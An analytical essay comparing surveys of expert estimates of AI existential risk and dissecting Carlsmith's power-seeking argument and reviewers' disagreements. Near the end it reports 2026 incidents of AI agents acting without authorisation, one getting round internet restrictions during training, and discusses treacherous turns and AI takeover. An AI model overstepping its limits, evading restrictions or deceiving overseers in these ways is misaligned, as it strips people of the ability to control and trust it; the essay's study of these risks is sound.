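The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. At least a quarter of respondents therefore put the chance of disaster at 50% or higher, and nine put it at 70% or higher.

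The mean is higher than the median because a few very high answers pull it up, so the median is the better guide to what a typical leader thinks. If five people answer 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 50%, the median is 25% and the mean is 29%. If the last person answers 90% instead, the mean rises to 37% but the median stays at 25%. In the leaders' survey, the mean without the nine most pessimistic people was at most 28%.

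The question didn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Most of the others were probably thinking mainly of AI, but the 25% covers every cause, so the typical estimate for AI alone may be lower.

The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and differences over timing account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

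### Where the leaders wanted more effort

Respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The possible use of AI by people to seize power scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less work.

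That second result is compatible with serious worry about misaligned AI, because the question was about changes to current spending, and misalignment already gets a lot of attention. One respondent explained that all the problems were extremely important and that their answers showed which ones seemed most neglected. It was also unclear whether spending more on one danger had to mean spending less on another, so some respondents may have voted for more of nearly everything while others divided up a fixed budget.

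The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work. Someone who thinks AGI is close has more reason to worry that nobody will solve alignment in time.

Respondents chose up to three types of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI, and would have given it the highest score.

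### Complaints about the guest list

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said the organisers had chosen guests partly because they already agreed with a particular cluster of ideas. They had then recommended memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, including several about human takeover, and polled the guests. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and disliked seeing the results described as the views of the field's leaders.

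An organiser conceded that the attendees were heavily selected, but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much. Attendees soon decided by vote which memos were most prominent, and they voted heavily for those about the dangers of obedient AI. Many had probably thought about these questions long before, and many probably completed the survey before reading the memos. The organiser's main conclusion was that leaders hold a wide range of views.

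The reply is reasonable about the memos, but the problem with the guest list remains. Another commenter named five groups that the critic's cluster leaves out: MIRI, PauseAI supporters, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. More guests from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it, so it is hard to say which way the selection biased the result.

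### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Five years earlier, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports their answers to two questions about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first was about this happening because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and the second was about it happening because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended.

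The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Some respondents thought research alone wouldn't be enough. One gave 20% for the first question and 90% for the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but so was a much broader effort.

The answers to the second question varied widely between employers:

| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
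| Open Philanthropy (4 people) | 35% | 42.5% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Not stated (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

The Open Philanthropy figures come from four answers: 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%. One technical researcher at CHAI gave 15%. Nobody named DeepMind as their employer, although Bensinger had sent the survey there. These groups are too small to show what an organisation believes, and Bensinger warned that each answer was one person's view. Still, the gap between MIRI and the rest is large, and it fits the organisations' public statements.

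MIRI's staff only partly explain the high overall figures. Among people who named a different employer, the median for the second question was still 26%. On the first question, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would put the chance of such a disaster above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 people who identified themselves as researchers there did.

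None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance of extinction, and respondents to the same question had different outcomes in mind. One pointed out that a wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best possible one, and tried to give an answer between that reading and one in which the world ends. Another put the chance of failure at 96% and expected something close to instant death.

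### The 2020 survey of risk scenarios

An earlier survey, from August 2020, produced a much lower median. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). One of the organisers later reported an overall median of 10% and a mean of 23% for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. For the next 50 years, the median was 5%.

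The survey's main aim was to find out what kind of catastrophe researchers expected. Respondents assumed that a catastrophe had happened and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". In three scenarios, misaligned AI systems take control or gradually erode human influence. The other two are war and deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%.

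This suggests that many researchers were already worried about more than AI takeover well before the summit attendees asked for more work on human power grabs. In the best-known scenario, a single AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. About 69% of respondents considered this less likely than they had when they entered the field, though perhaps only because they thought another disaster would come first.

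Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

The difference between the 2020 and 2021 surveys is puzzling. Clarke and colleagues asked about a broader range of causes, including war and misuse, so their median should have been higher than Bensinger's 30% for AI systems that don't do what their users want, but it was only 10%. The surveys also went to several of the same organisations less than a year apart.

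Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in 2021. Bensinger also noticed that the 2020 respondents had picked from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. His own survey may have encouraged high answers, because respondents knew that he was worried. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% when they expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%. They gave their real estimate anyway, but others may not have.

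None of these explanations alone seems large enough to account for the whole gap. A small survey of AI safety researchers can apparently be off by a factor of three for reasons its organisers can't identify.

### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a much larger population in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they are interested in safety. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. The 1,321 who answered its general question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note.

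In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

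The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In the combined results, if two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, most researchers would have answered below 10%.

On the television programme covered in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the result as a median view of something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". That overstates the result, because the question also included disempowerment. The question also did not ask respondents to assume that development continues.

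The researchers who gave these figures disagreed about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% thought faster global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% preferred slower development and 29% preferred the current speed. A larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research. The researchers also worried more about other harms. For example, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

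### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. He did not report a typical probability of catastrophe, but 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

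That result is weaker than it sounds, because 43% of respondents to the same survey agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. They may think the risk deserves some attention but is smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

Field also tested whether experts knew the basic ideas of AI safety. He reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is MIRI's and Russell's point that AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as staying switched on. That is hard to reconcile with his table, in which 63% had never heard of the idea or had heard only the name, leaving 37% who knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most of these experts knew little or nothing about one of the main arguments for the danger.

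Respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain the concepts better. This might help, but the correlation doesn't show that reading about the concepts would change people's minds, because those who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it. Ten people, about 9% of the sample, worked on AI safety, and most of them came through a single fellowship.

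Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive progress. If this difference holds generally, AI Impacts' surveys may understate concern among the people building the most advanced systems, because AI Impacts recruits from conferences where company researchers now publish less.

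### Forecasters and a recent poll

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Even without seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

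Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record is only a limited guide to how accurately they can estimate a risk through 2100. They also made their estimates before ChatGPT was released.

The most recent poll of AI researchers is from October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be good. The share who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance is no higher than AI Impacts found in 2024, but the poll is small and its question was different, so it can't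 show whether the summer's events changed researchers' estimates.

### The results together

| Group | Date | Sample | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% |
| People working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger) | May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | 20% |
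| Same group | May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | 30% |
| AI safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | 10% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Same | 10% |
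| AI experts in the forecasting tournament | 2022 | Part of 169 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Part of 169 | Same | 0.38% |
| Machine learning experts (Field) | Published 2025 | 111 | Agreement with statements about AI risk | No probability reported |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | 103 | AI-caused catastrophe this century | Not reported; over 40% gave at least 10% |

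### Who chooses to work on AI safety

The leaders' median is five times the AI researchers' median from 2023 and two and a half times their median from 2024. Much of the difference could come from who enters AI safety. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 30%, and the other 900 put it at 3%. If half of the worried group and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 50 worried people and 18 unworried ones. The median in the field would be 30%, although the median among all 1,000 researchers is 3%.

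The forum writer titotal similarly argued of the summit that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and don't go to meetings on existential security. This selection therefore also affects the leaders' estimates of when AGI will arrive.

Agreement among the leaders is weak evidence that they are right, since many people who would have disagreed never joined the field. This selection doesn't show that the leaders are wrong. Some of them may have joined because they studied the arguments carefully and found them sound.

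Surveying AI researchers with no connection to AI safety creates a different problem. They are less likely to have started with a firm belief in the danger, but they may have thought very little about it. They may also be unusually hopeful about AI, since they chose to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AGI forecasts, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

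Interviews have the same weakness, more obviously. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Neel Nanda, who put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who put it at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledged that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews are good evidence that insiders hold such views, but they can't show how many do.

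### Wording and missing answers

Like Christiano with his three estimates, a respondent could give different answers to several of these surveys without changing their mind. Someone might give a 4% chance to extinction from AI, another 16% to permanent disempowerment, and another 15% to a future that AI makes far worse in some other way. They would answer 4% in the forecasting tournament, 20% in an AI Impacts survey and 35% in the survey by Clarke and colleagues.

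Small changes in a question's wording can change forecasts a great deal. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds nearly identical, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later.

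Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames its extinction question. Another study, described by Portfolio, gives the complaint some support. More than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. But someone can believe there is a real 5% chance of extinction and still worry more from day to day about fraud or surveillance. The open question measures what is on researchers' minds, while AI Impacts asks them about extinction directly.

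Non-response adds further uncertainty. Of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited in 2024, about 10% replied. Suppose that 51% of those who replied would put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of the people who didn't reply would. The share among everyone invited would be

(0.1 × 51%) + (0.9 × 30%) = 32.1%,

and the median would fall below 10%. If the figure for the missing people were 70%, the share would be 68.1%. Nobody knows which is closer. The researcher who leads the surveys argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. A low response rate doesn't by itself prove bias, but a large sample can't correct for one if it exists.

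The summit survey may also be out of date, because it took place five months before the attack on Hugging Face. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), warnings from the AI safety community had become much more urgent. Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier and says that most of the community still expects the most extreme dangers to be a few years away and does not regard them as inevitable. A new survey of the summit's attendees might well find a median above 25%, but nobody has published one.

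## Why people who share the concern give such different estimates

People who worry about AI mostly agree that very powerful systems are coming. They disagree far more about how hard it will be to make those systems safe and whether humans could recover if some of them went wrong. The clearest evidence comes from a report Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2021, because the foundation also published reviews and estimates from a dozen people with very different views.

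### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans. He divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

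| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
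| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

This is a probability of permanent disempowerment, which may not include extinction. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the six claims. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to above 10% but left the six figures in the report unchanged.

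He never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which had probably influenced his judgement.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Nate Soares gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the risk at 77% or more using a shorter version of the argument, then gave rough answers to all six claims. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also gave estimates well above Carlsmith's. Neel Nanda's estimate was slightly higher than Carlsmith's, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad gave far lower ones. In 2023, Open Philanthropy funded the forecasting company Good Judgment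 to put the same claims to a group of superforecasters.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
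| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares and Thorstad nearly agree that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Most of the difference comes from their answers to two questions. Soares thinks there is a 90% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build, while Thorstad puts it at 0.1%. If major damage occurs, Soares puts the chance that humanity permanently loses power at 95%, and Thorstad at 0.5%.

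The same two claims explain much of the smaller gap between Soares and Carlsmith. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's answers on those two and kept his own for the other four, his estimate would rise from 5% to about 27%. If he adopted only Soares's answer about when the technology will arrive, it would rise to less than 7%.

Most of the reviews predate ChatGPT, and the lowest answers about feasibility now look hard to defend. But raising those answers would still leave some reviewers with low estimates. If Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner were certain that such systems would arrive and changed nothing else, their answers would multiply to 1.4% and 2.1% respectively. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures with help from other AI systems. He thought the values of any systems they failed to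 correct might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

The philosopher David Wallace is an exception. He estimated the overall risk at 2%, largely because he gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. If he had been certain they would be, his other answers would put the risk at 17%.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three claims. They expected powerful AI and thought that aligning it would probably be hard, but they were much more confident than he was that people would contain the damage. Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat after seeing their answers, but he didn't find their written arguments very persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their record on long-term questions.

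### Whether six steps make the answer too low

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the multiple stage fallacy, which Liron Shapira also saw in Matthew Adelstein's estimate. A forecaster who gives every claim about 50% and multiplies the probabilities gets about 1.6% from six claims and 12.5% from three, whatever the claims are about.

The problem gets worse if the claims share a cause. Suppose two claims each have a 50% chance of being true. If they are unrelated, both will be true 25% of the time. If a single fact decides both, such as whether AI improves very suddenly, both will be true 50% of the time. Forecasters find this hard to allow for because they have to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true.

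Some of the reviewers' numbers fit Soares's objection. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' answers multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. These gaps could also arise because some disasters wouldn't satisfy all six claims, and because the product of a group's median answers needn't equal the median of its overall estimates.

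Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. An appendix to his report gives a version with only three claims, which also comes to about 5% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20). In his replies to Soares, he argued that some predictions depend on many separate things going a certain way. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. Reducing an argument to one or two steps can hide how much has to go wrong.

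Soares answered that survival might also need several things to go right. For example, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If the chances of these were 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem.

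Soares sensibly suggests making estimates of this kind in both directions. But the format can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, because his own probabilities for the six claims still multiply to 69%. They mainly disagree about AI and how people will respond to it.

### Whether safety methods will work on much stronger systems

Researchers can test an alignment method only on existing systems, and MIRI thinks success on those reveals little about whether the method would work on a system able to take over. Soares compares the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that their code won't have bugs. If developers catch an AI planning to kill people, he expects them to retrain it until the plans no longer appear, which might remove only the visible signs.

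Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will simply do what their training rewards. He doesn't find MIRI's comparison with evolution very persuasive, because engineers will be trying to stop AI from acquiring goals of its own, and no one was doing that when humans evolved. He also thinks it misleading to imagine a company pressing a "big red deploy button" with no idea what will happen. Companies release systems in stages and can restrict them when something goes wrong.

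Anthropic's August 2026 study is some of the best recent evidence for his side. The company asked Claude, working as an automated researcher, to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other AI models, including deception and flattery. Anthropic reported improvements on all ten without any loss of capability. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between a model's original safety score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20%.

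The best methods also worked on tests that Anthropic had withheld from Claude, and in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger according to Anthropic's paper, or 4.7 times larger according to the company's summary. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both hope that AI will help with alignment before it becomes superhuman, and this study makes that hope more credible.

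This does not refute MIRI's argument, however. A model 4.5 times larger may be only modestly more capable, and it is not a superintelligence. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, whereas MIRI worries most about failures that nobody can see until it is too late. Even on deception, 15% of the gap remained.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studies a closer analogue of the problem of how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker model, which stood in for the human. Anthropic reports that the agents did better than human researchers. It has also found that teams of AI agents reach more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, so a method that makes one model behave well may fail when a developer runs many copies of it together.

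In a stricter test, researchers would commit to a method in advance, then apply it to models several generations more capable, in which a separate team had hidden dangerous behaviour. Repeated success should lower MIRI's estimate, and repeated failure should raise Carlsmith's. Neither result would show for certain how an AI would behave when it first had a real opportunity to take over, so the two sides might still disagree.

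### Whether there will be time to correct mistakes

Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems that seek power will necessarily get it. He can imagine increasingly severe failures, such as AI stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, each leading to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, some countries turned away from nuclear power even though it was useful. He expects that an AI disaster that killed 50 million people would make governments willing to ban research, and perhaps to threaten one another's computing centres.

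Soares thinks such a disaster is unlikely because few systems could cause one without also being able to kill everyone. He says AI might pass through that range of ability "in a weekend". He also expects people to ignore any warning they get. In 2021, he predicted that even a pandemic costing $10 trillion would not lead governments to end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith called this example fairly compelling and said he was considering a higher probability for his fifth claim.

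A person's estimate can depend heavily on how suddenly they expect AI to advance. Well before ChatGPT, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah told AI Impacts that he saw about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists. If AI advanced by a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with much less confidence. These figures are consistent only if he thought a sudden jump was at most about 14% likely (0.10 ÷ 0.70). Someone who agreed with him about the risk in each case, but thought a sudden jump was 80% likely, would have put the overall risk above 56%.

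Both sides can find support in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at more than one company acted without authorisation. The incidents killed nobody, and the companies took the warning seriously enough to change their behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

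But the pause in August didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models showed. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, probably because of better training, though it couldn't identify a single cause of the incidents.

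The summer's events count against the idea that the first clear warning will also be the last. They don't refute Soares's narrower claim, because the damage was far below a trillion dollars and the agents were nowhere near able to disempower humanity. OpenAI could shelve its model only because its tests revealed the problem, and Anthropic described a more worrying case in which the tests revealed nothing.

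The next few generations of models should provide better evidence. Carlsmith's corrections are working if the failures developers fix stay fixed as models become more capable, but not if the same failures return in forms that are harder to detect. The time between generations also matters, because taking six months to find and fix a fault is too slow if AI research becomes so automated that a much stronger model arrives every six weeks.

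### How much weight arguments deserve before there is data

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so everyone's estimate rests partly on theory. Thorstad trusts such theory very little. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results that seem to show that AI agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. One of these results is by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument that AI would seek power, and without one he gave the third claim a probability of one in a thousand.

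Others find the arguments plausible but inconclusive. Paul Christiano once told AI Impacts that AI reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests. Both took MIRI's arguments seriously enough to work on the problem, but expected some part of them to turn out to be wrong.

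MIRI replies that caution requires opposite assumptions in forecasting and engineering. In Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that only half the expected number of drivers will pay the toll, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, mostly in fifteen-ton lorries. Rob Bensinger thinks many machine learning researchers reason like the accountant when they should reason like the engineer.

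This is good advice for deciding how cautious to be, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is. An engineer who designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic doesn't believe that much traffic will come. Likewise, a person can support strict precautions because MIRI might be right and still put the risk at 5%.

The record of past predictions doesn't clearly favour either approach. The economist Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that, judging by how most technologies develop, AGI was probably centuries away, and that the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones that had produced little. His prediction now looks badly wrong. Yudkowsky's theory-based prediction about the village idiot and Einstein also failed.

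*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims closely related to Carlsmith's, including that some AI systems will develop misaligned goals and seek power to achieve them. It was written before the incidents of 2026, which have begun to provide data.

Since then, AI agents have pursued goals in ways nobody authorised, as you would expect from MIRI's theory. Christiano had already said that he would change his mind if he saw a small-scale "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it sees a chance to gain by betraying people. The summer's incidents only partly fit that description. The agents broke rules, but it isn't clear that any had been waiting for an opportunity. Still, by November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed than before.

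The two sides could learn more by writing down conflicting predictions before the next models appear. If the theory is right, more capable models should try to gain resources or avoid shutdown more often, even where training never rewarded it. If the behaviour comes from particular faults in training, it should disappear when developers fix those faults.

### Whether governments can agree to slow down

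In his 2021 review, Soares wrote that giving researchers much more time would take coordination that civilisation seemed "categorically incapable" of organising. MIRI now campaigns for that coordination because it considers it the least unlikely of its options to succeed.

Carlsmith was also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. But he noted that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that societies have largely avoided human cloning. One anonymous reviewer thought climate change was the wrong comparison, because almost anyone can emit carbon dioxide but very few organisations will be able to build the most advanced AI. That seems right as long as training such systems requires enormous computing centres. If the cost falls far enough, a treaty will have to control more organisations.

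In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Four days later, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

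Sceptics about a treaty have the stronger case so far, because the accord is voluntary, neither agreement limits what anyone may build, and Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. People who hope for a treaty can answer that rivals usually talk before they agree to limits, and that a year earlier even talks on superintelligence seemed remote. An agreement that let inspectors count chips or halt a training run would be much stronger evidence that governments can slow development, especially if a country obeyed it to its own disadvantage.

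### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that people in AI safety have increasingly split over whether to race to build superintelligence. The camp he calls "Race to superintelligence safely" thinks somebody will build it anyway, so their own company or country should do it first. The other camp, "Don't race to superintelligence", thinks racing could end in extinction, disempowerment or tyranny.

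Members of both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The two camps split over the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a conditional ban on superintelligence and which Stuart Russell supported. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did.

A missing signature is weak evidence of what an individual believes. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark that he would sign if he weren't afraid of the effect on his career. The statement also leaves "superintelligence" loosely defined, so two signers may want to ban different things. Tegmark did this deliberately, because he thinks lawmakers can settle the wording once they have the political will for a ban.

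Some people in this debate don't fit neatly into either camp. Tegmark associates the racing camp with voluntary commitments and the other camp with binding safety standards like those for new medicines. But Dario Amodei is building advanced AI and also wants laws that could block his own company's training runs. Karnofsky works for Amodei, though he would pause AI development worldwide if he could.

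One effective altruist reposted Tegmark's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum and concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement, at least measured by money, power and influence, belonged to the racing camp. For this reason, the writer no longer really identified as an effective altruist. Another member replied with the results of a forum poll in which 39 people had voted. The vote counts below are calculated from the percentages.

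| Preferred policy | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% |
| Pause AI now in some form | 10 | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 8 | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 12 | 31% |
| Neutral | 2 | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe US laboratory | 2 | 5% |

Fifteen of the 39 wanted AGI stopped or paused immediately, and another eight would pause under some condition. Only two wanted to go faster. The poll is weak evidence about the movement as a whole, because even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and these voters chose to take part. The writer who had reposted Tegmark also objected that no large donor had voted, nor had anyone representing Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours. The poll is some evidence that ordinary forum users don't favour racing, but it isn't evidence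 against a complaint about the people who control the money.

### Why a probability doesn't decide the question of a pause

Whether somebody should support a pause in AI development depends on how they think it would change the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and thinks governments could enforce a pause that would reduce it to 4%. Another puts the risk at 60% but expects a pause to collapse and leave the least careful developers in the lead, raising it to 65%. The first person has good reason to support the pause and the second to oppose it, even though the second person's estimate of the risk is six times as high.

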